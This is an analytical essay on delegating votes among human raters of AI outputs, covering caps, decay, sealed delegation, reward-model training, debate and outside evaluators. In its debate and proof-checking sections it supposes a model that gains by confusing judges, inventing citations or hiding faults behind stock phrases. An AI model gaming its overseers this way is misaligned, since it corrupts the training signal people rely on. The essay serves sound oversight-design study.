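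A company could check whether Dev judges items as Ana would by asking her to judge some of those she had delegated. But if they disagreed, it couldn't tell whether she knew less than Dev or had different values. Agreement among raters isn't a better guide. Coyne considers it a suitable check when raters are applying a common standard, but not when they represent a divided public. Delegation also inflates agreement, because Dev's four votes are always the same.

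### Who should settle a disagreement

Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should handle disagreement deliberately, using methods from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine their members' preferences. They expect this to make AI systems fairer, less likely to miss something important, and more widely accepted. A panel could select several replies for the model to combine into a list of common views, or have the model vary its answer, instead of picking one winner. Different groups could also have their own AI systems, though this might divide people unnecessarily.

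These methods require a record of what people disagree about, and a delegated vote hides it. If Ana's vote reaches Dev, the panel has no record that she wanted a gentler reply. In Dhillon and colleagues' model, partisans who ignore the evidence make the truth harder to find, but on a question of value, a firm preference for gentleness may be what the panel needs to record.

The voting method affects whether a rater can gain by exaggerating. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks a reply deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. By giving it 0, this rater pulls the average down from 5 to 4. The median stays at 6, so exaggerating has no effect on it. But a final delegate with more than half the votes sets the median alone.

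Coyne gives two reasons for leaving some of these decisions to designers. A company has a legitimate interest in how its product speaks to users, so it isn't morally required to consult others about whether the tone should be excited or neutral. If the company keeps the decision, it is also clear who is responsible for any harm. Delegation would make responsibility even less clear, since Ana could blame Dev, Dev could say that he acted for others, and the company could blame the panel. But Coyne also notes that designers are a small, arbitrary group, and favours letting public authority decide whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer. That question has a factual answer, but refusing to give it is a political choice.

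A cancer specialist may know better than Ana how patients react to a survival figure, which is a good reason to consult the specialist about distress. But that knowledge doesn't determine how much distress is worth accepting for the sake of candour. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether experienced raters should have more weight, but experience seems a poor reason to give them more weight in deciding how much distress to accept.

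The company's claim is strongest on matters of style and weaker on whether a model should volunteer a prognosis, because patients bear the consequences. A company can follow a panel's verdict and still be responsible for the decision, so concern about responsibility doesn't settle the matter. But giving raters the final say, with or without delegation, wouldn't by itself give patients a say, and Ana's consent to be represented by Dev covers only her own vote.

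## Rules that limit a delegate's weight

On the panel of seven, Dev decides alone because nothing stops him from receiving three colleagues' votes. A platform could cap the number of votes he casts, split delegated votes among several nominees, reduce a vote's weight each time it is passed on, forbid raters to pass on votes they have received, or hide delegations while people are still making them. Researchers have studied these rules through proofs and simulations, but not with people who rate AI outputs.

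Most of the examples below use the same panel, in which Ana delegates to Ben, Ben to Chloe and Chloe to Dev. The other three raters, Eli, Farah and Gus, judge for themselves.

### Caps

With a cap of three votes, Dev can cast his own vote, Chloe's and Ben's, but Ana must judge the item herself. To win, Dev then needs at least one of the other four to vote with him, because together they can outvote him.

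Kahng and colleagues used a cap to show that a central administrator can escape their impossibility theorem. Brubach, Ballarin and Nazeer (2022), in *Characterizing Properties and Trade-offs of Centralized Delegation Mechanisms in Liquid Democracy*, describe the procedure, called GreedyCap:

1. All raters tell the administrator which better judges they would accept as delegates.
2. The administrator finds the person with the most approvals and gives them their approvers' votes, up to the cap.
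3. The administrator sets that group aside and repeats the step with everyone who remains.
4. Anyone whose vote has not moved by the end judges the item.

Kahng and colleagues proved that this procedure does no harm on large panels and still has positive gain. When all 1,000 raters in the star network delegate to the one expert, the panel is right 70 percent of the time. With a cap of 32 votes, about the square root of the panel's size, 969 people still judge for themselves and the panel is right 99.5 percent of the time.

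Only someone who sees the whole network can run this procedure, because a rater in the star cannot tell whether five or 500 others have chosen the same expert.

When a rule limits a delegate's weight, some people who want to delegate cannot. Brubach and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee a right to delegate and impose a cap smaller than the whole group. With two people and a cap of one, for example, neither can delegate to the other. On a rating panel, a rater who feels unqualified but cannot delegate would have to judge anyway or abstain.

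The administrator may also have to make arbitrary choices. Suppose that on a panel of nine with a cap of three, five raters would accept only Dev as a delegate and two would accept either Dev or Farah. All seven accept Dev, but the cap lets him take only two of their votes. If he takes two from the first five, Farah can take the other two, and the final weights are 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1. If he takes the two votes that could have gone to Farah, she gets none, and the final weights are 3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Brubach and colleagues suggest breaking such ties at random.

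Caps are also easy to evade. LiquidFeedback's developers have pointed out that people can always delegate outside the system by copying someone's ballot. If 69 of the raters whom the cap prevented from delegating copied the expert's verdict, the panel's accuracy would fall to 81 percent, the same as if 100 people had delegated. The official record would still show the expert with 32 votes. A company could make copying harder by hiding verdicts until everyone had judged, but colleagues could still tell one another their verdicts.

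### Several nominees

In *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy*, Gölz, Kahng and colleagues propose a voluntary alternative to caps. Delegators name several people they trust, and a central program picks one nominee for each delegator so that the final delegate with the most votes has as few as possible. A simpler version handles people in the order they arrive. When a newcomer names two people, the program follows both chains to their ends and picks the nominee whose final delegate has fewer votes.

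Letting delegators name two nominees instead of one greatly slows the growth of the largest weight. Gölz and colleagues study the growth process behind the upward model, in which each newcomer may delegate to a random earlier member. With one nominee each and half the members delegating, the first member's expected weight rises from 113 votes in a group of 10,000 to 1,128 in a group of a million. With two nominees, the largest weight in a group of *n* members grows only as log₂(log *n*), plus a bounded amount. The log₂(log *n*) term rises from 3.2 to 3.8 between the same two group sizes.

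A heavy delegate gains a vote only when both of a voter's nominees lead to heavy delegates. If a tenth of possible nominees lead to heavy delegates, a newcomer who picks two at random will pick two of these only 1 percent of the time. Each further level of weight is therefore much rarer than the last. Computer scientists use the same method to spread jobs across servers.

In simulations with up to 5,000 people, the advantage persisted when popular members attracted more nominations, as long as nominations rose no more than in proportion to popularity. Most of the benefit came from adding a second nominee, and some remained when only part of the group named two. Picking a nominee at random gave almost none of the benefit. The method failed when popularity had a much stronger effect on nominations. In one set of simulations, about 99 percent of delegators named the heaviest voter twice, so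 the program had no alternative to choose.

Reducing the largest weight doesn't always improve accuracy. Suppose the 1,000 raters in the star would accept either of two experts, each with a competence of 0.7. The program splits the votes equally, which halves the largest share. But if a coin flip settles the experts' disagreements, the panel is still right 70 percent of the time.

The program also doesn't account for competence. On the panel of seven, suppose Ana would accept Ben or Eli, Ben would accept Chloe or Farah, and Chloe would accept Dev or Gus. The lowest possible maximum is two votes, which requires Ana's vote to go to Eli and Ben's to Farah. Chloe's vote can go to Dev or Gus without changing the maximum. If it goes to Gus, Eli, Farah and Gus have two votes each, so any two of them form a majority and Dev's single vote never affects the result.

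Brubach and colleagues object to this kind of arbitrary choice and show that the method can be unpredictable. In one of their examples, "no" wins by four votes to three. One voter then switches their delegation from a "yes" voter to someone whose vote had gone to "no". The program reroutes the votes to balance the weights, and "yes" wins by four to three.

Finding the best assignment is hard in the worst case. *The Cost Perspective of Liquid Democracy* (Alouf-Heffetz, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) studies an administrator who chooses which people should vote, given what each person's vote or delegation costs. If everyone names at most one acceptable delegate, the administrator can efficiently enforce a limit on weight or chain length. If each person names two, enforcing either limit is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. This difficulty probably matters little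 for a rating panel, since Gölz and colleagues found that an exact solver worked for groups as large as any that had used liquid democracy.

Another option is to let one vote depend on several people. *Unravelling multi-agent ranked delegations* (Colley, Grandi and Novaro, 2021) describes a system in which voters can have their vote follow the majority of a trusted group, with a backup vote in case the delegations form a cycle. If Ana named three independent colleagues, each right 70 percent of the time, her vote would be right 78 percent of the time. But if 1,000 raters all named the same three colleagues, those three would still decide the outcome.

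### Votes that lose value

In "viscous" democracy, a vote shrinks each time it moves. If each step multiplies its value by a factor α between 0 and 1, a final delegate's weight is

weight = Σ α^(steps from the delegate),

where the sum covers the delegate and everyone whose vote reaches them. The chain from Ana to Dev has three steps.

| Rater | Steps from Dev | Value of vote if α = 0.8 | Value of vote if α = 0.5 |
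|---|---|---|---|
| Dev | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 2 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Ana | 3 | 0.512 | 0.125 |
| Dev's total weight | | 2.952 | 1.875 |

Without decay, Dev's four votes always beat the other three. With a factor of 0.8, Eli, Farah and Gus can narrowly outvote him if they agree. The same is true of any factor below about 0.81, though the margin grows as the factor falls. But if Ana, Ben and Chloe all delegated directly to Dev, a factor of 0.8 would leave him with 3.4 votes, and he would again decide alone. In the star network, the factor makes no difference once everyone has delegated, because the expert is the only person voting.

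Whether decay helps depends on who is at the end of the long chains. *Optimizing Viscous Democracy* (Armstrong, Alouf-Heffetz and Talmon, 2024) gives an example with three final delegates. One of them, at the end of a long chain, is right 90 percent of the time. Without decay, this delegate decides alone. With enough decay, any two of the three form a majority. If the other two are each right 80 percent of the time, accuracy rises from 90 to 93 percent. If they are each right only 40 percent of the time, accuracy falls to 59 percent (the article gives 77 percent, which doesn't fit the stated accuracy rates).

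A moderate decay factor is sometimes best. In another example, three people with a competence of 0.5 are each at the end of a chain of 30, while six people with a competence of 0.8 each represent a group of five whose other members delegate to them directly. Accuracy is 94 percent for factors between 0.25 and 0.5. With stronger decay, all nine have nearly equal weight and accuracy is 91 percent. With no decay, accuracy is only a little over 50 percent because the three people who are guessing hold three-quarters of the votes.

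Armstrong and colleagues also simulated groups of 100 voters on several kinds of network. When average competence was below one half, having no decay was usually best. Above one half, the best factor was usually between 0 and 0.5, and decay raised accuracy by up to 10 to 20 percent over ordinary liquid democracy. However, a fixed share of voters always delegated, and a factor of zero discarded their votes, as if they had abstained. The results show that weakening delegated votes can be better than counting them in full, but not that decay improves on having everyone judge for themselves.

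The music recommender in *Liquid FM* (2015) uses the same formula and needs no rule for cycles, because a vote's weight shrinks toward zero as it circulates. On a rating panel, somebody in the cycle would still have to judge the item. *Generalizing Liquid Democracy to multi-agent delegation* (2022) penalizes long chains and lets people split their votes among several delegates. The penalty makes possible stable arrangements, which ordinary liquid democracy often lacks.

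Armstrong and colleagues concede that decay departs from "one person, one vote" and may be unsuitable where equality is essential. The inequality matters little when raters are only helping a company find a correct answer, but it would be a serious defect if they were voting on their own behalf, because Ana's vote would count about half as much as Dev's.

### One-step delegation

A platform could also forbid raters from passing on votes they have received. Ben could then accept Ana's vote only if he judged the item himself. Chloe would hold only her own vote, so she could still delegate it to Dev. Ben and Dev would have two votes each, and neither could decide the outcome alone.

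This rule protects people from surprises further along the chain. Brubach and colleagues quote a report in *Der Spiegel* about Martin Haase, a member of the German Pirate Party. Many others had delegated their votes to him and expected him to support a motion on a basic income in 2010. Instead he transferred their votes to another member, who voted against it, and the motion failed. About 50 people then withdrew their delegations.

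The disadvantage is that Ana's vote can no longer reach a chemist whom only Ben knows. A less strict version, which Brubach and colleagues call breadth-first delegation, lets voters rank several delegates and always uses the shortest available chain. It can override a voter's wishes, because a last choice who votes directly takes priority over a first choice who delegates. Whether it reduces concentration in practice is an open question.

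A one-step limit does not prevent votes from concentrating when everybody already knows who the best judge is. Strnad describes voters who can see everyone's competence and keep searching until they find nobody better. Their votes all end up with the most competent person, and a one-step rule would still let them delegate to that person directly.

### Could shorter chains concentrate power?

Grossi and Nitsche argue that forbidding or penalising further steps in a chain could lead people to delegate straight to a prominent voter, giving that voter more lasting power. In systems like LiquidFeedback, a long chain adds few votes because somebody along it usually votes first, as in the earlier example of Dev's expected weights, whereas direct delegations keep adding up.

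In the panel of seven, for example, Dev casts two votes if Ana, Ben and Chloe keep their original choices as far as a one-step rule allows. If they respond to the rule by all naming Dev, he casts four and decides alone. The three blockchain organisations in which delegates couldn't pass votes on also had very powerful delegates, although unequal token ownership explains much of that. No study has compared how people delegate with and without a limit on chains. Nitsche helped to develop LiquidFeedback, which has no such limit, and so has an interest in the question.

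The argument assumes that everyone has the same probability of voting and that people decide independently. Grossi and Nitsche acknowledge that the first assumption is a simplification. Paid raters may very rarely judge items they could delegate, because delegating is much quicker. The next table gives Dev's expected weight when he judges the item.

| Chance that each of the others judges | Chain of three people | Three direct delegations |
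|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 3.7 |
| 1% | 3.9 | 4.0 |

A chain limits Dev's power only if its members often judge items themselves. If raters never see the items they have delegated, they can't judge them, and Dev still gets four votes.

Independence is probably a worse assumption for raters. Suppose everyone judges the easy half of the items, and everyone except Dev delegates the hard half. Each of the others then judges half the items, so the model predicts an expected weight of 1.9 for Dev. But he has one vote on each easy item and four on each hard one, an average of 2.5, the same as with direct delegations. With 10,000 people in the chain, the average would be 5,001 votes instead of the predicted two. Chains would then give no protection on hard items, where one delegate's mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed.

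These objections weaken the claim that chains restrain power, but not the warning about how people may respond to a limit on a delegate's weight. A company that introduced such a limit would need to check whether its raters had moved their votes to the same few delegates.

### Sealed delegation

The rules above change how a platform counts votes. *Resilient Liquid Democracy*, by Li and Pournaras, instead changes what people can see while choosing a delegate. Voters submit encrypted choices that nobody can read until voting closes. The system then publishes every delegation so that anyone can check the count. Voters also rank backup delegates and can add a vote of their own in case all of these fail.

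Li and Pournaras tested the idea in simulations, because no large system with sealed delegations exists. They based most of these on a vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, where about 1,700 residents distributed points among local projects without delegating. They estimated expertise from 222 voters' survey answers, mostly from how well people said they understood local politics. In the simulations, the less expert half delegated to members of the top tenth, favouring people of similar age, district and political views.

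When delegations were public, simulated voters chose one after another and could see how many delegations each person already had. The model multiplied a delegate's attractiveness by (1 + *c*)^*h*, where *c* is the number of delegations received so far and *h* is the strength of herding. When choices were sealed, *h* was zero. The most popular delegate received 14 percent of first-choice delegations with sealed choices and 64 percent with public choices and an *h* of 1.5.

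Delegates in the Aarau simulations could not pass votes on. To study chains, Li and Pournaras built a separate, abstract model with 150 voters and ran it 15 times.

| | Public delegations | Sealed delegations |
|---|---|---|
| Effective number of delegates | About 1 | About 10 |
| Largest share of the votes | Nearly 100% | About 24% |

Li and Pournaras attribute the near-total concentration to strong herding, in which doubling a delegate's votes more than doubles their attractiveness. The contrast doesn't come from the Aarau data, and nobody has measured how strongly people herd when they delegate. In a study the article cites, herding was weaker than proportional in 70 percent of 47 online social networks. The near-total concentration is therefore better read as a result for an extreme case than as a forecast.

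Sealing alone didn't make delegation accurate. Li and Pournaras define accuracy as agreement with the result if everyone had voted. Accuracy was 0.847 when the less expert half abstained, and 0.825 when they all delegated under sealing and delegates voted their own preferences. Strong herding reduced it further, to about 0.76.

The backup votes had a clearer benefit. In simulations of twenty other budget votes, the 30 percent of delegates with the most votes were absent. With one delegate per voter and no backups, 26 percent of all votes went uncounted. When every delegator also supplied backup delegates and a vote of their own, the loss was necessarily small, at 3 percent, because only the absent delegates' own votes were lost. On a rating panel, requiring a fallback judgment from every delegator would cancel out the time that delegation is meant to save.

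A company wouldn't need encryption to hide delegation counts from its raters, because the raters already rely on the company to tally their votes. But the counts would be harder to keep hidden than in a single election. If the company published each batch's delegations afterwards, raters would know the popular delegates before the next batch. If it never published them, Ana couldn't find out where her vote had gone. Raters could also recommend delegates to each other in private, and hiding the counts does nothing if everyone already knows who the only chemist is.

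### The rules compared

The next table applies each rule to the panel of seven. Dev's competence is 0.8, and the other six all have a competence of either 0.55 or 0.7. Errors are independent, and the raters don't change their choices in response to the rule.

| Rule | Accuracy if the others are at 0.55 | Accuracy if the others are at 0.7 | Dev's share of the votes cast | What the platform must know | Easiest way around it |
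|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges | 68% | 89% | 14% | Nothing | Copy Dev's verdict |
| Chain with no limit | 80% | 80% | 57% | Each rater's delegate | None needed |
| Cap of three votes | 79% | 84% | 43% | Every delegate's total weight | Copy Dev's verdict |
| Two nominees, Chloe's vote to Dev | 70% | 83% | 29% | All nominations | Name only one person |
| Two nominees, Chloe's vote to Gus | 57% | 78% | 14% | All nominations | Name only one person |
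| Decay with a factor of 0.8 | 76% | 85% | 50% | The length of every chain | Delegate directly to Dev |
| One step only | 71% | 86% | 29% | Who has received votes | Delegate directly to Dev |
| Sealed choices | 80% | 80% | 57% | Each rater's delegate, kept hidden | Recommend Dev in private |

Sealing makes no difference here because the choices are fixed. It could help only by changing whom people choose.

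The cap, decay and the one-step rule all produce results between those of direct voting and the unrestricted chain. Compared with the unrestricted chain, they lose some accuracy when Dev is much better than the others and gain some when he is only slightly better, so they reduce the risk for a company that doesn't know how much better he is. The two-nominee rule can do worse than both direct voting and the unrestricted chain, because it may take votes away from the best judge. When the other six have a competence of 0.7, none of the limits is as accurate as having everyone judge.

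## Building delegation into AI oversight

No published study appears to have let people who rate AI outputs pass their votes along a chain. The Hoover Institution's *Liquid Democracy* (2025), which introduces a talk by Hall, lists AI oversight among the real-world applications of transferable votes but gives no example. The closest work covers a website where people rate videos, computer programs that delegate to one another, and an experiment that divided rating between people and an AI.

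### The nearest work

Users of the website Tournesol compare pairs of YouTube videos and mark which one they would recommend more widely, much as a rater compares two replies. Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues (2024), in *Solidago*, describe the software behind it, which combines more than 190,000 comparisons. Users whose email addresses are hard to fake start with a trust score of 1 and can vouch for others, who can vouch in turn. A person's trust is

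trust = min(1, starting trust + 0.8 × Σ (voucher's trust / (5 + number of people the voucher vouches for))).

Trust shrinks quickly along a chain of vouches. If Ana has a trust score of 1 and vouches only for Ben, he gets 0.13, and if Ben vouches only for Chloe, she gets less than 0.02. Ana keeps her vote and still has to judge the videos herself, so vouching isn't delegation. Hoang and colleagues suggest adding liquid democracy in future work because most people are not very active on the platform, but they mention security and group dynamics as concerns.

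Armstrong and Larson (2024), in *Liquid Democracy for Low-Cost Ensemble Pruning*, tested delegation chains on classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. They trained 350 simple classifiers on one batch of labelled data at a time. After each batch, the least accurate classifiers delegated their votes to more accurate ones and dropped out. In the version tuned for accuracy, delegation raised accuracy from 86.0 to 90.9 percent on a spam-filtering dataset and from 91.0 to 94.7 percent on another. It changed accuracy by about a point or less on five other datasets and lowered it from 86.9 to 84.3 percent on one. Training took less computation on all eight datasets. An earlier study by the same researchers, with only one round of delegation, had found little benefit.

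The best method in these tests made a classifier less likely to receive votes if its final delegate already held many. Armstrong and Larson note that sending every vote to the most accurate classifier would soon have given it a majority. This supports limiting how many votes one delegate can hold, but delegation was much easier in the experiment than it would be on a rating panel, because the labelled data showed how accurate each classifier was and a central program chose every delegate.

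Armstrong and Larson also calculate that cases in which every possible delegation does harm make up fewer than one in ten million for 11 voters and 11 questions. This is weak reassurance, because they treat every pattern of right and wrong answers as equally likely, and a panel with one harmless delegation available may still choose a harmful one.

*Liquid Ensemble Selection for Continual Learning* (Blair, Armstrong and Larson, 2024) extended the method to data that change over time. Delegation improved on ordinary training, but in the paper's main method it decided only which classifiers learned from each batch, and every classifier voted on predictions.

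Of the three, only the experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, involved people rating AI outputs. The researchers asked 475 people recruited online whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. Individuals were right 75.1 percent of the time, a majority of the five or six people who judged each sentence was right 80.6 percent, and an AI rater was right 87.7 percent. The researchers kept the AI's verdict where it was confident and used the human majority on the other 280 of the 1,918 sentences. Accuracy rose to 89.3 percent, and to 91.3 percent when the people could see evidence that the AI had found.

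The platform decided who judged what, so this was routing rather than delegation. The results do show how far real raters are from independence. If five people were each right 75.1 percent of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 90 percent of the time, rather than the observed 80.6 percent.

### Comparisons that train a reward model

A reward model is a program that predicts which of two replies raters would prefer. The company fits it to raters' comparisons and then trains the AI model to write replies that it scores highly. A rater could delegate a comparison outside their field. They might see only the question before passing it on, while the final delegate would see the question and both replies.

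Suppose Dev is a final delegate who prefers the longer of two equally good replies 80 percent of the time, while the other raters choose each equally often. In the standard model of comparisons, the difference between two replies' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first. One common training method multiplies the AI model's odds of writing the first reply rather than the second by exp(score difference / β), where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the model's odds by the raters' odds to the tenth power. The following figures are illustrative and assume that the model initially wrote long and short replies equally often.

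| Dev's share of the votes | Votes for the longer reply | How often the trained model writes the longer reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50.7% | 57% |
| 10% | 53% | 77% |
| 40% | 62% | 99% |

A fairly small imbalance in the votes can therefore produce a strong tendency in the model. In practice, the effect would probably be smaller, because training stops before the method reaches this limit and the reward model fits the votes imperfectly.

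The tilt is worse if the company keeps only the panel's verdict and not how the votes split. With 18 of 45 votes, Dev loses only when at least 23 of the other 27 raters oppose him, which almost never happens if each is equally likely to choose either reply. The longer reply then wins about 80 percent of the time instead of 62. The company could reduce the tilt by storing each person's own judgment and counting it once when fitting the reward model, but it would then lose whatever accuracy the extra weight had added.

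### Verdicts in debates

In a debate, a judge who cannot follow the arguments could delegate their vote to someone who reads the transcript. Judges could delegate before the debate, which saves them time, or after reading it, which lets them take into account how hard it was to follow. Delegating afterwards adds a risk, because a model that can fool Dev but not the other judges would gain by making the debate so confusing that they give him their votes.

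The measure that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues use for debate shows how one delegate's weakness changes what the models learn. It compares the judge's belief in a model that argues for the true answer with the judge's belief in one that argues for the false answer:

advantage of truth = log(*p* for the true answer) − log(*p* for the false answer).

In a debate where both models argue at the same time, the two probabilities add up to one. Suppose Dev puts only 20 percent on the true answer whenever the false side invents a citation, while the other judges put 80 percent on it. If the panel's probability is the weighted average of the judges' probabilities, the advantage of truth is 1.05 when Dev has a tenth of the weight and 0.24 when he has two-fifths. It falls to zero when he has half, and above that, training rewards the model for inventing citations.

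Delegating votes to better judges also assumes that debate helps human judges. *Human-AI Complementarity* included a condition in which people saw an AI-written case for each side. They were no more accurate than people without help, and less accurate than people who saw only search results and evidence. This test was limited because the debate had a single turn and covered only sentences on which the AI was unsure.

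### Parts of a larger task

When each rater checks one step of a long proof, a rater may delegate their step to someone else. The delegate sees the step and perhaps the lines it depends on, but not necessarily the whole proof. If each step has one checker, delegation doesn't give anyone more than one vote on a step, but it may leave one person checking most of the proof.

Suppose a 40-step proof has one faulty step, equally likely to be any of the 40, hidden behind the phrase "by a similar argument". Most raters would catch the fault 70 percent of the time, but one rater, Dev, always lets the phrase pass. The panel catches 63 percent of such faults if Dev checks four steps and other raters check the rest, but only 17.5 percent if he checks 30. A model trained on these verdicts would learn to use the phrase wherever it couldn't complete a proof.

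Measuring concentration one item at a time would miss this problem, because every step has a single judge with a weight of one. The company would have to count each person's share of all the steps. It could also require two checkers for each step and refuse delegations that would give both checks to the same person. Tournesol's settings include a comparable safeguard, which requires at least three contributors to rate a video before the site can recommend it.

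### A panel of 45 raters

The following example compares five ways of running a panel, using illustrative numbers throughout. A company employs 45 raters, 15 trained in each of chemistry, programming and mathematics. Each rater is right 75 percent of the time in their own subject and 55 percent of the time in the others, and their errors are independent. A judgment takes four minutes, close to the pace in Google DeepMind's later experiments, and delegating or abstaining takes 15 seconds.

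Under direct voting, all 45 raters judge a chemistry item. Under free chains, the 30 outsiders delegate, and some of the chemists may too. The result depends on who ends up with the votes, so the table gives one case in which six chemists hold 24, 9, 6, 3, 2 and 1 votes and another in which every chemist holds three. With a cap of five votes, nine chemists are the final delegates. Under abstention, all the outsiders step aside. Under the last rule, everyone judges, and the company sets the optimal log-odds weights using test items with known answers, which take up a tenth of the raters' work.

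| Rule | Judgments per item | Minutes of work | Accuracy | Largest share of the weight | Effective number of raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct voting | 45 | 180 | 94.8% | 2% | 45 |
| Free chains, most votes with one chemist | 6 | 34 | 75.0% | 53% | 2.9 |
| Free chains, votes spread evenly | 15 | 68 | 98.3% | 7% | 15 |
| Chains with a cap of five | 9 | 45 | 95.1% | 11% | 9 |
| Abstention | 15 | 68 | 98.3% | 7% | 15 |
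| Weights from test items | 45 | 200 | 98.5% | 5% | 26 |

Free chains can be among the best or by far the worst, depending only on how the outsiders spread their votes. At their best, they give the same verdicts as abstention, because adding two votes to every chemist doesn't change the outcome. Delegation would do better than abstention if it moved votes towards the best chemists, but here all 15 are equally good.

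Capped chains seem to offer the best balance of accuracy and time. Nine chemists are slightly more accurate than all 45 raters and take a quarter of the time. The company could get the same result without delegation by sending the item to any nine of its chemists, so delegation helps only when raters know who is good at chemistry and the company doesn't.

These results also assume that people judge themselves and each other correctly. If three of the nine capped delegates are outsiders with an undeserved reputation, accuracy falls from 95.1 to 88.5 percent. Direct voting doesn't depend on such judgments and stays at 94.8 percent. If 30 people abstain at random, as participants in the moving-dots experiment nearly did, accuracy falls from 98.3 to about 83 percent. Weighting each rater by the share of test items they answered correctly minus one half gives roughly 96 percent accuracy when there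 are only 20 items per rater in each subject.

Having three subjects limits the damage a single delegate can do, as long as each subject has different delegates. If Dev holds most of the votes only in chemistry, his taste for long replies affects a third of the training data. If his reputation also wins him most of the votes in mathematics, his taste affects two-thirds of the data, and mathematics verdicts are right only 55 percent of the time. A platform could guard against this by limiting each delegation to one subject and showing raters how a candidate scored in that subject alone.

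Because raters make some of the same errors, real panels would be less accurate than the table suggests, and going from nine judges to 45 would probably improve accuracy much less. This strengthens the case for using fewer people, but not for giving one of them most of the votes.

### AI systems as delegates

An AI rater would be an attractive delegate. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the AI was right 87.7 percent of the time and the average person 75.1 percent, so anyone comparing the two would delegate their vote to the AI. If everyone did, the panel would only match the AI's accuracy, which was better than the human majority's but worse than that achieved by splitting the rating between people and the AI.

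The difference comes from the 280 sentences on which the AI was unsure. The AI was right on 60.5 percent of them and the human majority on 71.3 percent, so using the majority's verdicts there gave a net gain of about 30 correct sentences. A rater who delegates every sentence to the AI loses this benefit of human judgment. Delegating only when the AI is confident would avoid the loss, but the platform can apply that rule without asking raters to delegate. The AI's confidence was the share of up to 50 repeated attempts that gave the same verdict, which no individual rater could have observed.

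AI raters have improved since that experiment, so people probably now have an advantage on fewer sentences. Human raters also improve with practice. Their average accuracy without help rose to 82.7 percent, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence then made them less accurate on the sentences the AI was unsure about. A standing delegation to an AI could therefore become outdated as either the AI or the raters improve. It might also keep raters from getting the practice that made them better, though nobody has tested this.

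Many separate delegation chains can end in the same model. In the panel of 45, suppose the 30 outsiders delegate chemistry items to three AI products, ten to each, while the 15 chemists judge for themselves. The platform's records would show each product with about 22 percent of the votes and an effective number of 6.4. But if all three products run on the same underlying model, that model holds two-thirds of the votes and the effective number is 2.2. The chemists cannot outvote it even if they all agree. A cap on votes would have to apply to the underlying model rather than to each product. Even then, different models may share many errors.

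Requiring every chain to end in a person would solve only part of the problem. Chloe might receive 20 votes, ask an AI system for the answer and enter it as her own. The platform would record a human verdict, and the raters who trusted Chloe would have delegated to the AI without knowing it. Companies could look for such copying by planting items on which common AI systems are known to give the same wrong answer. A person who gives these wrong answers far more often than other raters is probably relying on AI.

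The danger is greatest when the delegate is the model in training or a closely related one. A model that makes a false claim when writing a reply may also rate that claim as true when judging one, and training would then reinforce the mistake. People outside the chain could correct the error only if they still had enough votes to change the verdict. A company would therefore have reason to let AI systems advise raters or judge separately, but not cast votes on behalf of humans.

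### One evaluator for several companies

Judgment can also become concentrated among the organisations that evaluate AI companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a six-person team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and, again, METR. METR has also investigated how AI agents behaved in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

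These are appointments rather than delegation chains, because each company chose its own evaluators, no evaluator passed a vote to METR, and METR's reports do not determine what either company does. So formulas for voting weight don't apply. But a mistake in METR's methods could affect the assessment of both companies, just as a final delegate's mistake affects everyone in the chain. On the other hand, a single evaluator can compare companies by the same standard and apply what it learns at one to the other.

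Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture, so the two companies have seven appointments spread over six organisations. The field may be more concentrated than that count suggests, because Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. On some questions, METR may be the only outsider with the relevant evidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as a reason for outside assessments. An outside evaluator can protect against a company's blind spots, but protecting against the evaluator's own requires a second evaluator with access to the same evidence.

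Readers also have to take much of METR's judgment on trust. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. That is much better than publishing nothing, but outsiders cannot check whether another expert would have read the evidence differently.

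SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published its terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the criticism, but not the point about authority. The company under assessment chooses the assessor, and the public that relies on the assessment has no vote to take back, unlike a rater who loses confidence in Dev.

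### An experiment that would test delegation

None of this shows whether delegation chains would make a rating panel more accurate. An experiment could settle this for questions with known answers if it used real AI outputs and people who already knew one another, such as working teams.

Each panel would have 45 raters and work in four blocks of 40 items, one each for direct voting, free chains, chains with a cap of five votes, and abstention. The researchers would randomize the order of the blocks. The items would be AI answers in chemistry, programming and mathematics, chosen so that a typical rater is right between 55 and 80 percent of the time. The answer key could come from computer-checked proofs in mathematics, hidden tests for programs, and established laboratory results in chemistry. A widely used AI system should get about a quarter of the items wrong, so that the researchers could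 see whether chains spread its mistakes.

In a later session, participants would judge every item they had delegated or skipped, as in the experiments by Berinsky and colleagues, so that the researchers could compare the results with direct voting. The researchers should pay for this session separately and not announce it beforehand, because people who expect to judge an item anyway have less reason to delegate it. They could check whether people put less effort into the later session by comparing it with the block of direct voting.

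The researchers can use the same judgments for two further comparisons. They can weight raters by their accuracy in the direct-voting block, then test those weights on the other blocks. They can also calculate what would have happened if the company had sent each item to raters trained in the subject, using the same number of judgments as the chains used. The second comparison matters most, because it tests whether raters know something about one another that the company doesn't.

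The main outcome would be the gain in accuracy over direct voting. The researchers would also record:

- minutes of work per item, including the time spent choosing a delegate
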